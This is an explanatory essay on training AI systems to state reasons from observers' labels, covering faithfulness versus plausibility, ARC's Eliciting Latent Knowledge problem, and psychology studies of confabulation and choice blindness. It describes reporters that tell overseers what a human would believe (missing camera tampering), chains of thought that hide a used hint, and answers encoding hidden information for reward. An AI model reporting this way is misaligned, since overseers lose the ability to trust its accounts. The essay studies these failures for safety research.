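# Training models on observers' guesses at an agent's reasons

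## Observers' reasons, agents' reasons and the meaning of faithfulness

Some AI systems state a reason for what they do. A driving system may output a sentence about why it braked, and a medical model may add a few lines about why it suspects heart disease. Developers often teach models to do this with example sentences written by people, and in many of these datasets the writer watched somebody else act and wrote down a likely reason. A model trained on these sentences becomes fluent at giving reasons, but it is harder to say whether those reasons describe the model's own workings, the minds of the people who acted, or only what an onlooker would tend to write.

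Suppose a dashcam shows a car slowing as it nears a junction, and an annotator who was never in the car explains the clip with "because the light is red". Engineers train a neural network on thousands of such clips and sentences. Later, while controlling a car, the network brakes at a junction and outputs "because the light is red". Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues took much the same approach in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*. For their BDD-X driving dataset, online workers watched dashcam video in the role of a driving instructor and wrote down what the driver did and why. One component of their system computed the car's acceleration and course, while another wrote the sentences. A driving VLA (vision-language-action model) does both jobs in one model, taking camera input and producing text as well as a driving trajectory.

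### Three sources, two gaps

A label that states a reason can come from an observer, from the person who acted, or from an experiment. The annotator's sentence is an *observer-attributed reason*, because the annotator, whether a person or a model, did not perform the action. If the driver had said why the car was slowing, during the drive or in a later interview, that would be an *actor-reported reason*. An experimenter can also look for causes without relying on anyone's opinion, for example by painting the red light out of the video, feeding the altered frames to the network and checking whether it still brakes. A factor that changes the output in such a test is a *measured cause*. Kim and colleagues knew of a technique of this sort, causal filtering, which discards the image regions that have no effect on the controller's output, but they left it for future work.

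The driver in the clip is the *labelled agent*, whose action the label explains. The network is the *reporting model*, which trains on the label and later produces explanations of its own behaviour. The annotator's sentence is two steps removed from the network's reasons, because it is a guess at the driver's reasons, and those may differ from the network's.

One gap lies between the observer's explanation and the labelled agent's reasons. The driver may have slowed for the red light, for the brake lights of the car in front, or because a passenger asked to get out, and the clip could look the same in each case. The annotator's sentence is a *rationalization*, an explanation that someone builds from the situation and the action without access to the process behind the action. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of their own labels. They also doubt that anyone could collect data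 in which drivers justify everything they do. They defend the labels by arguing that the visible scene usually reveals the reason, so the labels reflect the typical causes of driving behaviour. That seems fair for red lights, but the argument gets weaker as a scene leaves more explanations open.

The other gap is between the labelled agent and the reporting model, and better annotation does nothing to close it. Even a perfect report from the driver would still be about a person. The network may have learned to brake in response to brake lights ahead, because they tend to appear together with red signals in its training videos. "Because the light is red" would then explain the driver's braking but not the network's. Kim and colleagues concede that no human can explain what the controller "was thinking".

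The same separation appears in the opposite direction, when a language model gives reasons for a human's choice. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) asks when those reasons should count as an explanation. Wang argues that a reasoning trace can be faithful to the model's own computation and still miss whatever produced the person's choice.

A measured cause avoids both gaps, but only if the experimenter measured it in the reporting model itself, because a cause measured in a different network is still a fact about another agent.

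### Plausibility and faithfulness

The standard vocabulary for this problem owes much to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* distinguishes two properties that they urged researchers in natural language processing not to confuse. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it represents the process that produced the output. An explanation can have either without the other. Their example, a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then writes explanations for a model's decisions, closely resembles the braking network. They say that plausibility dominates in this case and nothing guarantees faithfulness. They worry most about explanations that are highly plausible but have low faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the explanation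 next to it, and takes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

Researchers commonly score a model's explanation by how closely it matches one that a person wrote. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, describe this as the general way to measure plausibility. It cannot measure faithfulness, because the score depends only on the two explanations and not on the model's computation. Suppose two networks both brake at a junction and output "because the light is red", but one responds to the signal and the other to brake lights ahead. The annotator gives that same explanation for both, so both get full marks, although only the first network's explanation is faithful. Collecting more or better human explanations would not tell the networks apart. Kim and colleagues were careful to call it a gain in plausibility when their model's sentences moved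 closer to the annotators'.

Jacovi and Goldberg add two reasons for keeping human judgement out of faithfulness tests. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Human reference answers also reflect what people think the model *should* have done, which is a poor guide to its actual reasons when it has made a mistake. If a driving network brakes for a shadow on the road, the faithful explanation is "because of the shadow", but an annotator who sees an empty road would mark it wrong.

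Agreement with a single human reference is a rough measure even of plausibility. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the examples of hate speech, where annotators with different backgrounds give different but equally valid explanations for the same decision, and medicine, where a layperson may be convinced by an explanation that a doctor would recognize as flawed.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input where it doesn't match the model's processing. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that such counterexamples prove little on their own, and that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs.

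### Explanations as claims about intent

Later the same year, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that their own criterion was incomplete. People explain behaviour through beliefs and goals (she drank the water because she was thirsty), a habit psychologists call social attribution, and the paper observes that they carry it over to machines. If a translation system keeps giving "doctor" masculine endings, users may conclude that it believes all doctors are male, though it has no explicit system of beliefs. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes research on social attribution as the study of how people explain one another's behaviour, as distinct from the real causes of that behaviour. Dashcam annotators are doing social attribution when they explain a driver's actions.

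In an invented example, a film reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. A two-part system classifies the review as positive or negative. A selector, which has learned to imitate the words that people highlight, picks out some words, and a predictor classifies the review from those words alone. Suppose that in the training data "Iran" goes with negative reviews even more reliably than "disappointed" does. The selector can then reach a negative verdict because of "Iran" but pass along "disappointed", since people avoid citing a country as their reason. The predictor outputs "negative", even though the word it received was not the basis for the selector's verdict.

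The highlight is faithful by the usual standard, because the predictor received only the word "disappointed". But replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" turns the verdict positive. A reader takes the highlight to mean that the system made an innocent error in reading a word of mild complaint, when the measured cause was the name of a country. The example is fictional, but it could arise whenever a model imitates human explanations and its verdict has a cause that humans would not write down.

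For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg dislike the word *rationale*, which suggests that somebody meant something by the highlight. The word is still used for any explanation that someone attaches to a decision, whether as highlighted input or as free text. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats both as standard forms of explanation, alongside step-by-step reasoning.

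### What an "actual reason" is

Philosophers separate the considerations that favour an action from those that move a person to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) calls them normative and motivating reasons. A red light is a normative reason to slow down, whether or not the driver has noticed it. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, sets out Donald Davidson's 1963 point that someone can have a reason to do something and do it, but for a different reason. A driver may know that the light is red but be slowing down to look for a phone.

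This makes the instructor's role an odd choice for the annotators. Instructors think about what makes a manoeuvre correct, so the role encourages annotators to give normative reasons, but their sentences are recorded in the dataset as reasons why the driver acted.

Philosophers disagree about what motivating reasons are. Davidson took them to be mental states, a desire together with a belief; most now hold that they are the facts, or supposed facts, that the person acts on. Othello, for example, kills Desdemona because of her supposed infidelity. She was faithful, and his false belief explains the killing. The dispute matters little for judging labels, because on either view the driver's actual reason involves something the driver believed or wanted, and that reason must have led the driver to act as they did.

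Drivers can be wrong about their own reasons. *Confabulation* is a sincere but false account of one's own reasons. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, would replace "false" with "ill-grounded", because a person with no access to the real cause may still name it by luck. In well-known experiments, shoppers said they had chosen items for their softness or colour, but their choices seem to have depended on where the items lay. So an actor-reported reason may itself be a guess, though the actor is better placed than an observer to make it.

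For a network, the nearest equivalent of an actual reason is a factor that alters the output when it changes. An *introspective explanation*, in Kim and colleagues' usage, draws on the system's internal state and represents causal relations between its input and its behaviour. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a faithful explanation must identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they combine, though it need not recite every internal computation. In their driving example, a vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, and the text output reports "no obstacles ahead", so engineers who believe the text will debug the wrong fault.

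Such factors are harder to identify than the definition suggests. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that removing a comma can change a language model's output, and that models sometimes still predict a sentiment after every word that expressed one is removed. An intervention may therefore reveal a quirk of the altered input, or miss a cause because the model relied on something it had memorised.

### Chain of thought and simulatability

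*Chain of thought* is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action. When a user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres, a model may work out the third side, 13, and then add all three to get 30. This text looks like a record of the computation but may not be one. If the prompt includes a false hint that the sides add up to 32, the model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. Barez and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and classified 217 of them as treating such text as an account of the model's reasoning and basing a method or a safety argument on it. They classified 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous systems this way.

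Researchers can also test an explanation by what it lets people predict. *Simulatability* is how well an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on other inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, illustrate it with two patients whose records differ only in age. If a model diagnoses heart disease in one and not the other, age made the difference, and a faithful explanation of either answer should have mentioned it. Their test gives a second model the first model's answer to one case, then asks it to predict the answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

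(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. A score of zero means the explanation didn't change the accuracy of the predictions, and a negative score means it made them less accurate.

Across 18 models, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma given to GPT-5.2, for instance, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

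A good score alone would not rule out rationalization, because an onlooker who knows how such decisions usually go can also write explanations that help with prediction. Mayne and colleagues therefore compared each model's explanations of its own answers with explanations written by other models that had given the same answers. The models' own explanations helped the predictors more, even when the outside model was stronger. They infer that the models have some *privileged access*, meaning an advantage in describing oneself over an outside observer who has the same behavioural data.

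## What the training objective rewards: the theoretical argument

Even if a driving network had some privileged access to what makes it brake, training it on observers' explanations would not reward it for using that access. The argument needs only basic probability, and it applies to any dataset whose annotators saw the scene and the action but not the process that led from one to the other.

### The report with the lowest loss

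Let *x* be the situation (the video of the junction), *a* the action (the car brakes), *z* the true cause of the action and *r* the label, meaning the reason that an annotator wrote down. To begin with, let one system be both the labelled agent and the reporting model, so that *z* is exactly what a faithful report would name. Annotators who see only *x* and *a* may disagree with one another, but *z* can influence what they write only through what they see. Given the situation and the action, then, the label is independent of the cause:

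p(r | x, a, z) = p(r | x, a)

Some real datasets meet this condition by construction. For the driving VLA in *XCoT-VLA* (2026), a team at the carmaker XPeng extracted manoeuvres from the trajectories of logged drives, covering three seconds before each decision to six seconds after it. They then asked several vision-language models to explain each manoeuvre in light of the scene, and kept the reason the models agreed on most. The team acknowledges that "the same geometric motion can have different causes" and uses the scene to choose among them. But the scene and the trajectory are *x* and *a*, so the label adds no evidence of why the driver acted.

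During training, the reporting model gives each possible label a probability, q. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the average of −log q over the labels that annotators actually wrote. A model loses nothing on a label it was certain of, and a great deal on one it rated nearly impossible. To be generous, let the model use *z* as well as *x* and *a*. Its average loss then splits into two parts:

E[−log q(r | x, a, z)] = H(r | x, a, z) + E[KL(p(r | x, a, z) ‖ q(r | x, a, z))]

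The first part, an entropy, measures how unpredictable the annotators' wording remains to someone who knows *x*, *a* and *z*. No model can lower it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies of the labels, and it is zero only when the two agree. Since p(r | x, a, z) equals p(r | x, a), the loss reaches its minimum only when

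q(r | x, a, z) = p(r | x, a)

and at that point *z* has no effect on the output. The model had the true cause available, and the best thing it could do with it was ignore it.

A report from such a model can still be right, and often will be when the scene makes the cause obvious. But it gives a listener no information about *z* beyond what the scene and the action already reveal. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because it only brings the model closer to p(r | x, a). Wang describes much the same kind of system, an outcome-conditioned rationale generator that writes reasons after receiving the decision, and argues that an evaluation such a system could pass does not isolate explanation.

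### A worked example

Suppose a driver brakes in the same way in many identical scenes, each with a red light and a slowing car ahead. The light is the true cause in 30% of the scenes and the car in 70%. Annotators find the light more striking, so they write "light" 80% of the time and "car" 20%, whatever the true cause.

A reporter that always says "light" matches 80% of the labels and 30% of the causes. A reporter that always names the true cause matches the label when the light was the cause and the annotator wrote "light" (0.3 × 0.8 = 24%) or when the car was the cause and the annotator wrote "car" (0.7 × 0.2 = 14%), for a total of 38%. A benchmark that scores agreement with annotators would therefore give the truthful reporter less than half the score of the one that always says "light".

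The log losses, measured in nats (natural-log units), follow the same order. The middle columns give the results if each reporter outputs its more likely word.

| Reporter | Matches label | Matches cause | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% "light", whatever the cause | 80% | 30% | 0.50 |
| True cause, with 60% confidence | 38% | 100% | 0.76 |
| True cause, with 95% confidence | 38% | 100% | 1.88 |

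The first figure is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, the minimum from the derivation. The last is −0.38 ln 0.95 − 0.62 ln 0.05. Much of the truthful reporter's penalty comes from its high confidence, as the middle row shows, but lowering that confidence can reduce its loss only to about 0.66. It reaches that loss when it gives the true cause a probability of 38%, which means it reports the true cause as less likely than not. It can get down to 0.50 only by dropping *z* altogether.

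Adding annotators makes the labels slightly less accurate here. If three people label each clip independently and the majority label is used, that label is "light" about 90% of the time and matches the true cause in 34% of clips instead of 38%. Voting reduces random variation but leaves the shared bias in place. The consensus step in *XCoT-VLA* has the same weakness if its vision-language models share a bias toward the label "light".

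The result holds even when observers are mostly right. If the light had caused 90% of the stops, the answer "light" would have been right 90% of the time but given no information about which stops were the exceptions. To test whether a reporter tracks causes, an experimenter needs cases where the scene and the action are alike but the cause differs.

### When observers' labels are good enough

The simplest way to avoid this problem is for *x* and *a* to determine *z*, and for observers to know the rule. When a car stops at a red light on an empty road, there is only one plausible reason, so nearly every annotator writes it and p(r | x, a) puts nearly all its weight on the true cause. Kim and colleagues had this situation in mind when they defended their dashcam labels. Both conditions matter, though. A credit-scoring network's output may follow entirely from the application form, but an onlooker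 who does not know how the network weighs the entries will still explain it badly.

Labels also improve when the observer sees evidence of the process, such as a recording of the driver's eye movements. The independence assumption then fails, and *z* helps predict *r*, by an amount that depends on the quality of the evidence. Suppose that in the same scenes annotators now write "light" 90% of the time when the light was the cause and 70% when the car was. The lowest-loss reporter will use *z*, but ignoring *z* raises the loss by only about 0.03 nats, so training only weakly favors learning to use it. Because "light" is still the more likely label in both cases, a model that always outputs its most likely answer would never say "car".

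The third exception arises because the derivation finds the minimum over all possible reporters with unlimited data, and real training stops well short of that. A model's prior knowledge, limited capacity or architecture could make the true cause easier to learn than the annotators' habits.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI researchers trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models often outperformed their supervisors, although the training rewarded them for copying. The researchers note that with infinite data, the strong models should learn to imitate their supervisors perfectly and lose this advantage. They saw the start of this in their runs. When the gap in strength was large, accuracy on the true answers often rose and then fell, well before the model had been through the data once. Stopping training at the best moment, which the researchers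 could identify only by checking against the true answers, recovered roughly 15 percentage points more of the gap between supervisor and fully trained model on language tasks. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a mathematical analysis of small networks with plentiful data, where the student corrects wrong labels early on and overtraining can undo the correction.

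Some labelling errors are harder to correct than others, however. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that networks tend to learn simple patterns first, which may help them avoid some labelling errors but makes them more likely to learn a systematic error that is itself simple. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites theoretical work in which students likewise inherit their teachers' systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows a correction. In the braking example, the annotators' bias is systematic, and the pattern "usually say light" is very simple.

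*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* found that larger student models agreed less with their supervisor's errors, but it also gives a reason not to rely on this result when the supervisors are people. The students had never trained on imitating small language models, whereas models that learn from human text are likely to become very good at predicting what people will say. An annotator's explanation of why a car braked is ordinary human text. The observer's guess may well be easier for a language model to learn than the cause of its own output.

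Architecture can also help by making the action depend on the stated reason. The planner in *XCoT-VLA* receives short reason tokens, such as one for holding at a red light, before it generates a trajectory, so the token can be part of what stops the car. But the planner also receives the camera input directly, and the design doesn't force it to rely on the token. Kim and colleagues tried a looser link, attention alignment, which ties the explanation to the image regions the controller attends to.

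### When a person acts and a network reports

So far, the same system has both acted and reported. With dashcam labels, the cause of the driver's action, *z*ₕ, is separate from the cause of the network's, *z*ₙ. The annotators wrote about the driver, so p(r | x, a) depends on the drivers and annotators and is the same whichever network trains on it.

The two networks in the earlier example brake at the same junction, one because of the red signal and the other because of the brake lights ahead. If engineers attach a reporter to each network and train both reporters on the same labels, the lowest-loss reporter is the same function in both cases. In a scene with both a red signal and a slowing car, it gives the same reason for both networks, and that reason is false for at least one of them.

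If perfectly honest and self-aware drivers replaced the annotators, the labels would give the drivers' actual reasons instead of observers' guesses. The best reporter would then say "car" with 70% probability and "light" with 30%. These probabilities would describe drivers more accurately, but they would depend on the controller no more than before. The likelier answer, "car", would always be right for the controller that follows brake lights and always wrong for the one that follows signals.

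A network that learned to drive by copying people may also have learned some of their reasons, so a human reason is a sensible first guess at why the network acts as it does. The training objective can reward anything better than a guess only if the labels vary with *z*ₙ itself, as they do in experiments that train models on measured causes of their own behaviour.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

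The best-known treatment of this problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety. It describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI's predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. Some sequences look good only because they tamper with the camera. The predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering to forecast the picture correctly, and the problem is how to extract that knowledge.

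The obvious approach is to attach a second output, a *reporter*, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" on cases that people can judge with confidence. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor has worked out about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* outputs what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video. The two give the same answers wherever the person is right, but when the tampering is too subtle for anyone to notice, the simulator still reports that the diamond is safe.

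The human simulator is the same as the report p(r | x, a). Christiano and colleagues say in an appendix that if the human labels contain any systematic error, the simulator can copy it and get a lower loss than the translator. They mostly set that case aside because they think there are promising ways to tolerate imperfect labels, such as penalising only answers that a person is confident are wrong. They mainly worry that the two reporters would have identical losses even with flawless labels, so something other than the labels would determine which one training produces. Explanations of driving are a worse case because the annotators do make mistakes.

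A reporter for a driving network may also have no representation of the network's reasons to translate. The predictor needs to represent the tampering to forecast the video, but a driving network can brake because of brake lights without representing that it is responding to them.

### Proposed remedies and their counterexamples

ARC evaluates training methods through a kind of game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" tries to describe a possible world where it produces the wrong reporter. One plausible world is enough to reject the method, even if that world is unlikely. The counterexamples below therefore show that a remedy could fail, but provide little evidence about how often it would.

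The first remedy is to have the actor label the data instead of the observer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool a colleague who is watching, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits number 9. The observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer now gets the wrong answer, while the translator gets the right one. Actors' labels are therefore better than observers' labels, but a more thorough simulator, which checks all hundred weaknesses using human concepts, would also match them. It would still miss an attack that exploits physics no human knows.

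Christiano and colleagues next consider ways to extend what the human labellers understand. AI assistants could teach them more science, but training may discover some knowledge with far less computation than it takes to explain it, so people could still fall behind an AI trained with the same amount of computation. Or people could adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, but that model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond".

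The remaining proposals accept that behaviour in training cannot separate the two reporters, and penalise features that the simulator ought to have.

| Penalise a reporter for | Why this might favour the translator | Counterexample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complexity | The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, the translator only a dictionary | For a large enough predictor, the dictionary is the longer of the two |
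| Computing time | The translator reuses work the predictor has already done | Imitating a person may be cheap in every training case, and searching a huge predictor may not be |
| Using the last stages of the prediction | The simulator needs the finished video, the translator only the events behind it | After a robber rigs the camera, it is certain what people will believe before it is certain whether the theft will happen |
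| Working with many different predictors | The simulator needs only the video, so it suits any predictor that makes one | A simulator can memorise its own predictor and output nonsense with any other |
| Inconsistency between similar cases | The simulator reports tampering only where a person could spot it | A reporter may learn to keep its false answers consistent |

They are more hopeful about the penalty on computing time than about the ideas they considered before it, and they say their argument against the consistency check is far from conclusive.

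ARC then invited the public to submit proposals and received 197 over the following January and February, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to proposals that got past every counterexample it had listed, then described a harder counterexample for each family of winners. The largest group of winners proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task, on the theory that true information is more useful than a forecast of human opinion. The reporter could earn that reward without being truthful by encoding useful information in its answers about things nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the Moon.

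Another winner, Sam Marks, proposed penalising sudden changes of answer. In a series of robberies, a thief might put a fake picture in front of the camera faster each time. Once the move is too quick for the camera to catch, the simulator's answer flips, though almost nothing about the event has changed. The Alignment Research Center objected that a predictor might represent the world in something like sentences. Inserting "not" would then reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing the predictor's internal state, so an honest translator's answers would also change suddenly.

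### Progress since 2021

The problem is still unsolved, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves part of why it is difficult. The paper restates the problem using diagrams that show which variables influence which, and which of them each party can observe. It calls an answer honest if it gives the value that the system itself considers most probable. Its theorems cover "robustly capable" systems, which would still earn the most reward possible however conditions changed. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and the way they arise is learnable, then every such system is dishonest and reports what the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favor some robustly capable systems over others *may* still produce one that reports what the evaluator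 would believe.

The first theorem seems to count against observer labels, because annotators who overrate the traffic light are making learnable mistakes. It isn't conclusive, though, since no real network is optimal under every possible change, and Friedl and colleagues consider questions about the state of the environment, in a vocabulary that the people and the system share, rather than questions about a system's own reasons. Their second theorem also leaves open the option of using a method that does discriminate, such as examining what happens inside the network.

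The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* recasts the task as distinguishing two cases in which the predictor forecasts a picture of a safe diamond, one where the diamond stays in place and one where somebody rigs the camera. A detector would flag the second case because the forecast holds for an unusual reason, without needing a truthful reporter. Christiano returned to lead the centre in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of a network's behaviour in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and build a better training loss from those predictions. He gives the centre about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

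*Split Personality Training* (2026) uses ordinary training to give a model a second, "honest" persona that reviews what the main model did. Most of the paper's measured results come from a single test model, and the persona sometimes writes an accurate review but then gives the wrong pass or fail mark.

Harris and colleagues keep the flawed feedback but state in each training prompt what kind of evaluator it came from. At deployment, they describe a better evaluator than any in the training data. In one experiment, they trained a small language model on politically slanted text, with each example labeled with its slant, and then asked for "unbiased" answers. The model's answers were even-handed 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained on the same text without labels and 82% for the original model before it was trained on any slanted text. In a second experiment, the method cut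 the rate at which a model accepted users' wrong sums from 48% to 22% on average, although the model failed to learn the distinction in three of the nine training runs.

The same trick would be easy to try on driving data. Researchers could add a note to each label that the writer only watched the video, then ask the trained model for the explanation that someone who knew the real cause would give. It is doubtful that this would work, because the model has read nothing about why it brakes. When a prompt describes a better evaluator of political writing or arithmetic, a language model can draw on the many balanced political texts and correct calculations it has read.

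## Psychology experiments on how people explain their own choices

Asking drivers to explain their own braking would improve on an onlooker's guesses only if drivers know why they brake. Psychologists have tested this kind of self-knowledge for about fifty years. They typically change something in a situation, measure how behaviour changes, and then ask people what influenced them. In the early experiments, the reasons people gave often didn't match the measured causes. Some recent experiments have found people much more accurate, and much of the dispute is now about which influences people can report.

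### Influences that people overlook

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In their best-known study, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

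In another study, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Some pairs, such as "ocean–moon", were meant to bring a particular answer to mind, in this case the brand Tide. Across eight such pairs, memorising the pair raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

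Sometimes people reversed cause and effect. Students watched one of two versions of an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one and cold and intolerant in the other. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group said that these traits had made them dislike the teacher, when in fact their dislike had lowered their opinion of the traits.

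People also said they were influenced by things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the description said it increased the impact.

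These studies are a poor guide to how often people are wrong about their own reasons in daily life, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations where they expected errors. But they report that their own predictions of what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller raised a deeper objection in a 1978 reply. Each participant experienced only one version of the situation, so only the experimenter, who had data from both groups, could observe the difference between versions. In the detergent experiment, if 10% of students name Tide without the cue and 20% with it, then about half of the cued students who named Tide would probably have done so anyway. For them, "my mother uses it" may be the right explanation, but the experimenter cannot tell from the data which students they are. Nisbett and Wilson had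 partly conceded this, writing that participants may often have been correct that something else mattered more. The objection doesn't defend the explanations given by the other half, and it is weaker for the stockings, because the pairs were identical and no real difference in quality could have influenced the choice.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection on different grounds, arguing that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process. A shopper might accurately remember looking at each pair in turn and settling on the last one, without knowing why it appealed. This is a reasonable defence of the shopper's memory, but someone who wants to know what caused the choice would still get the wrong answer.

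### Actors who agree with observers

If people do not observe the causes of their behaviour, their fluent explanations must come from somewhere else. Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows designed an experiment to find out where. They asked women to read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre, and varied five facts independently:

- whether the file described her as attractive
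- whether it described an excellent academic record
- whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk
- whether she had been in a serious car accident
- whether the reader expected to meet her

The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, and then reported how much each fact had influenced each rating. Nisbett and Bellows could calculate a fact's real influence by subtracting the average rating without it from the average rating with it. Separate observers, who never saw the file, answered questions such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked that person.

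| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' predictions | Correlation of readers' reports with real influences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers agreed with the observers on every rating, but they were right only about intelligence, where the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson infer that both groups relied on the same theories about what causes what. Their culture has clear ideas about the evidence for intelligence, so the shared theories were accurate for that rating. They were inaccurate for liking, which depends on things people do not expect, such as whether they are about to meet the person.

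Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a guest who says that a party was fun because of the people. The guest may only have asked why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that no personal enemies were there. This is rationalization in the sense defined earlier, except that the person rationalizing is the one who acted. Self-reports produced this way can be right without any special access. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test, in which a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

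Smith and Miller criticised the statistics, reanalysed the experiment and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them. The published correlations are fragile because each compares averages for just five facts, and with five points a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The three low figures are therefore compatible with a fair amount of self-knowledge. Averages can also hide differences between individuals. If the spilled coffee made the applicant less appealing to one reader and more appealing to another, both could report this correctly even though the average effect was zero.

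Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected that similarity between actors' and observers' answers is a confounded test. Two people can reach the same answer by different routes, as when one feels that a room is cold and the other reads the thermometer, so agreement on a correct answer is weak evidence of a shared method. Shared wrong answers are stronger evidence, and Nisbett and Bellows found them for liking, sympathy and flexibility, as far as five data points can show. Adair and Spinner also thought that demand characteristics, the cues from which participants can infer what an experimenter expects, could account for much of Nisbett and Wilson's data.

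Later researchers tried to improve the design, but by the late 1980s the psychologist Peter White had concluded that further refinement would probably be pointless. White pointed out that nobody could assume a simple relationship between introspective access and accurate reports.

### Choice blindness

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to study a single person's explanation of a single choice. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

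Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when those they identified in interviews afterwards are included. They detected more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Some participants justified their choice with a feature that only the face they had not chosen had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they liked her dark hair. A few gave a reason that fitted only the face they had chosen, so some trace of the original choice survived.

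The effect also occurs with other senses. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) describes an experiment in which people tasted two jams or smelled two teas and picked one. The experimenters secretly switched the contents of the containers before participants sampled their supposed choice again and explained it. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the experimenters swapped cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit.

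Independent raters found that explanations of swapped faces were as emotional, specific and confident as explanations of real choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues looked for subtler differences in a second study, *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006). Participants detected 27.5% of the swaps. The researchers compared 163 explanations of undetected swaps with 228 of real choices, using word counts and a statistical measure of similarity in meaning, and found very few differences.

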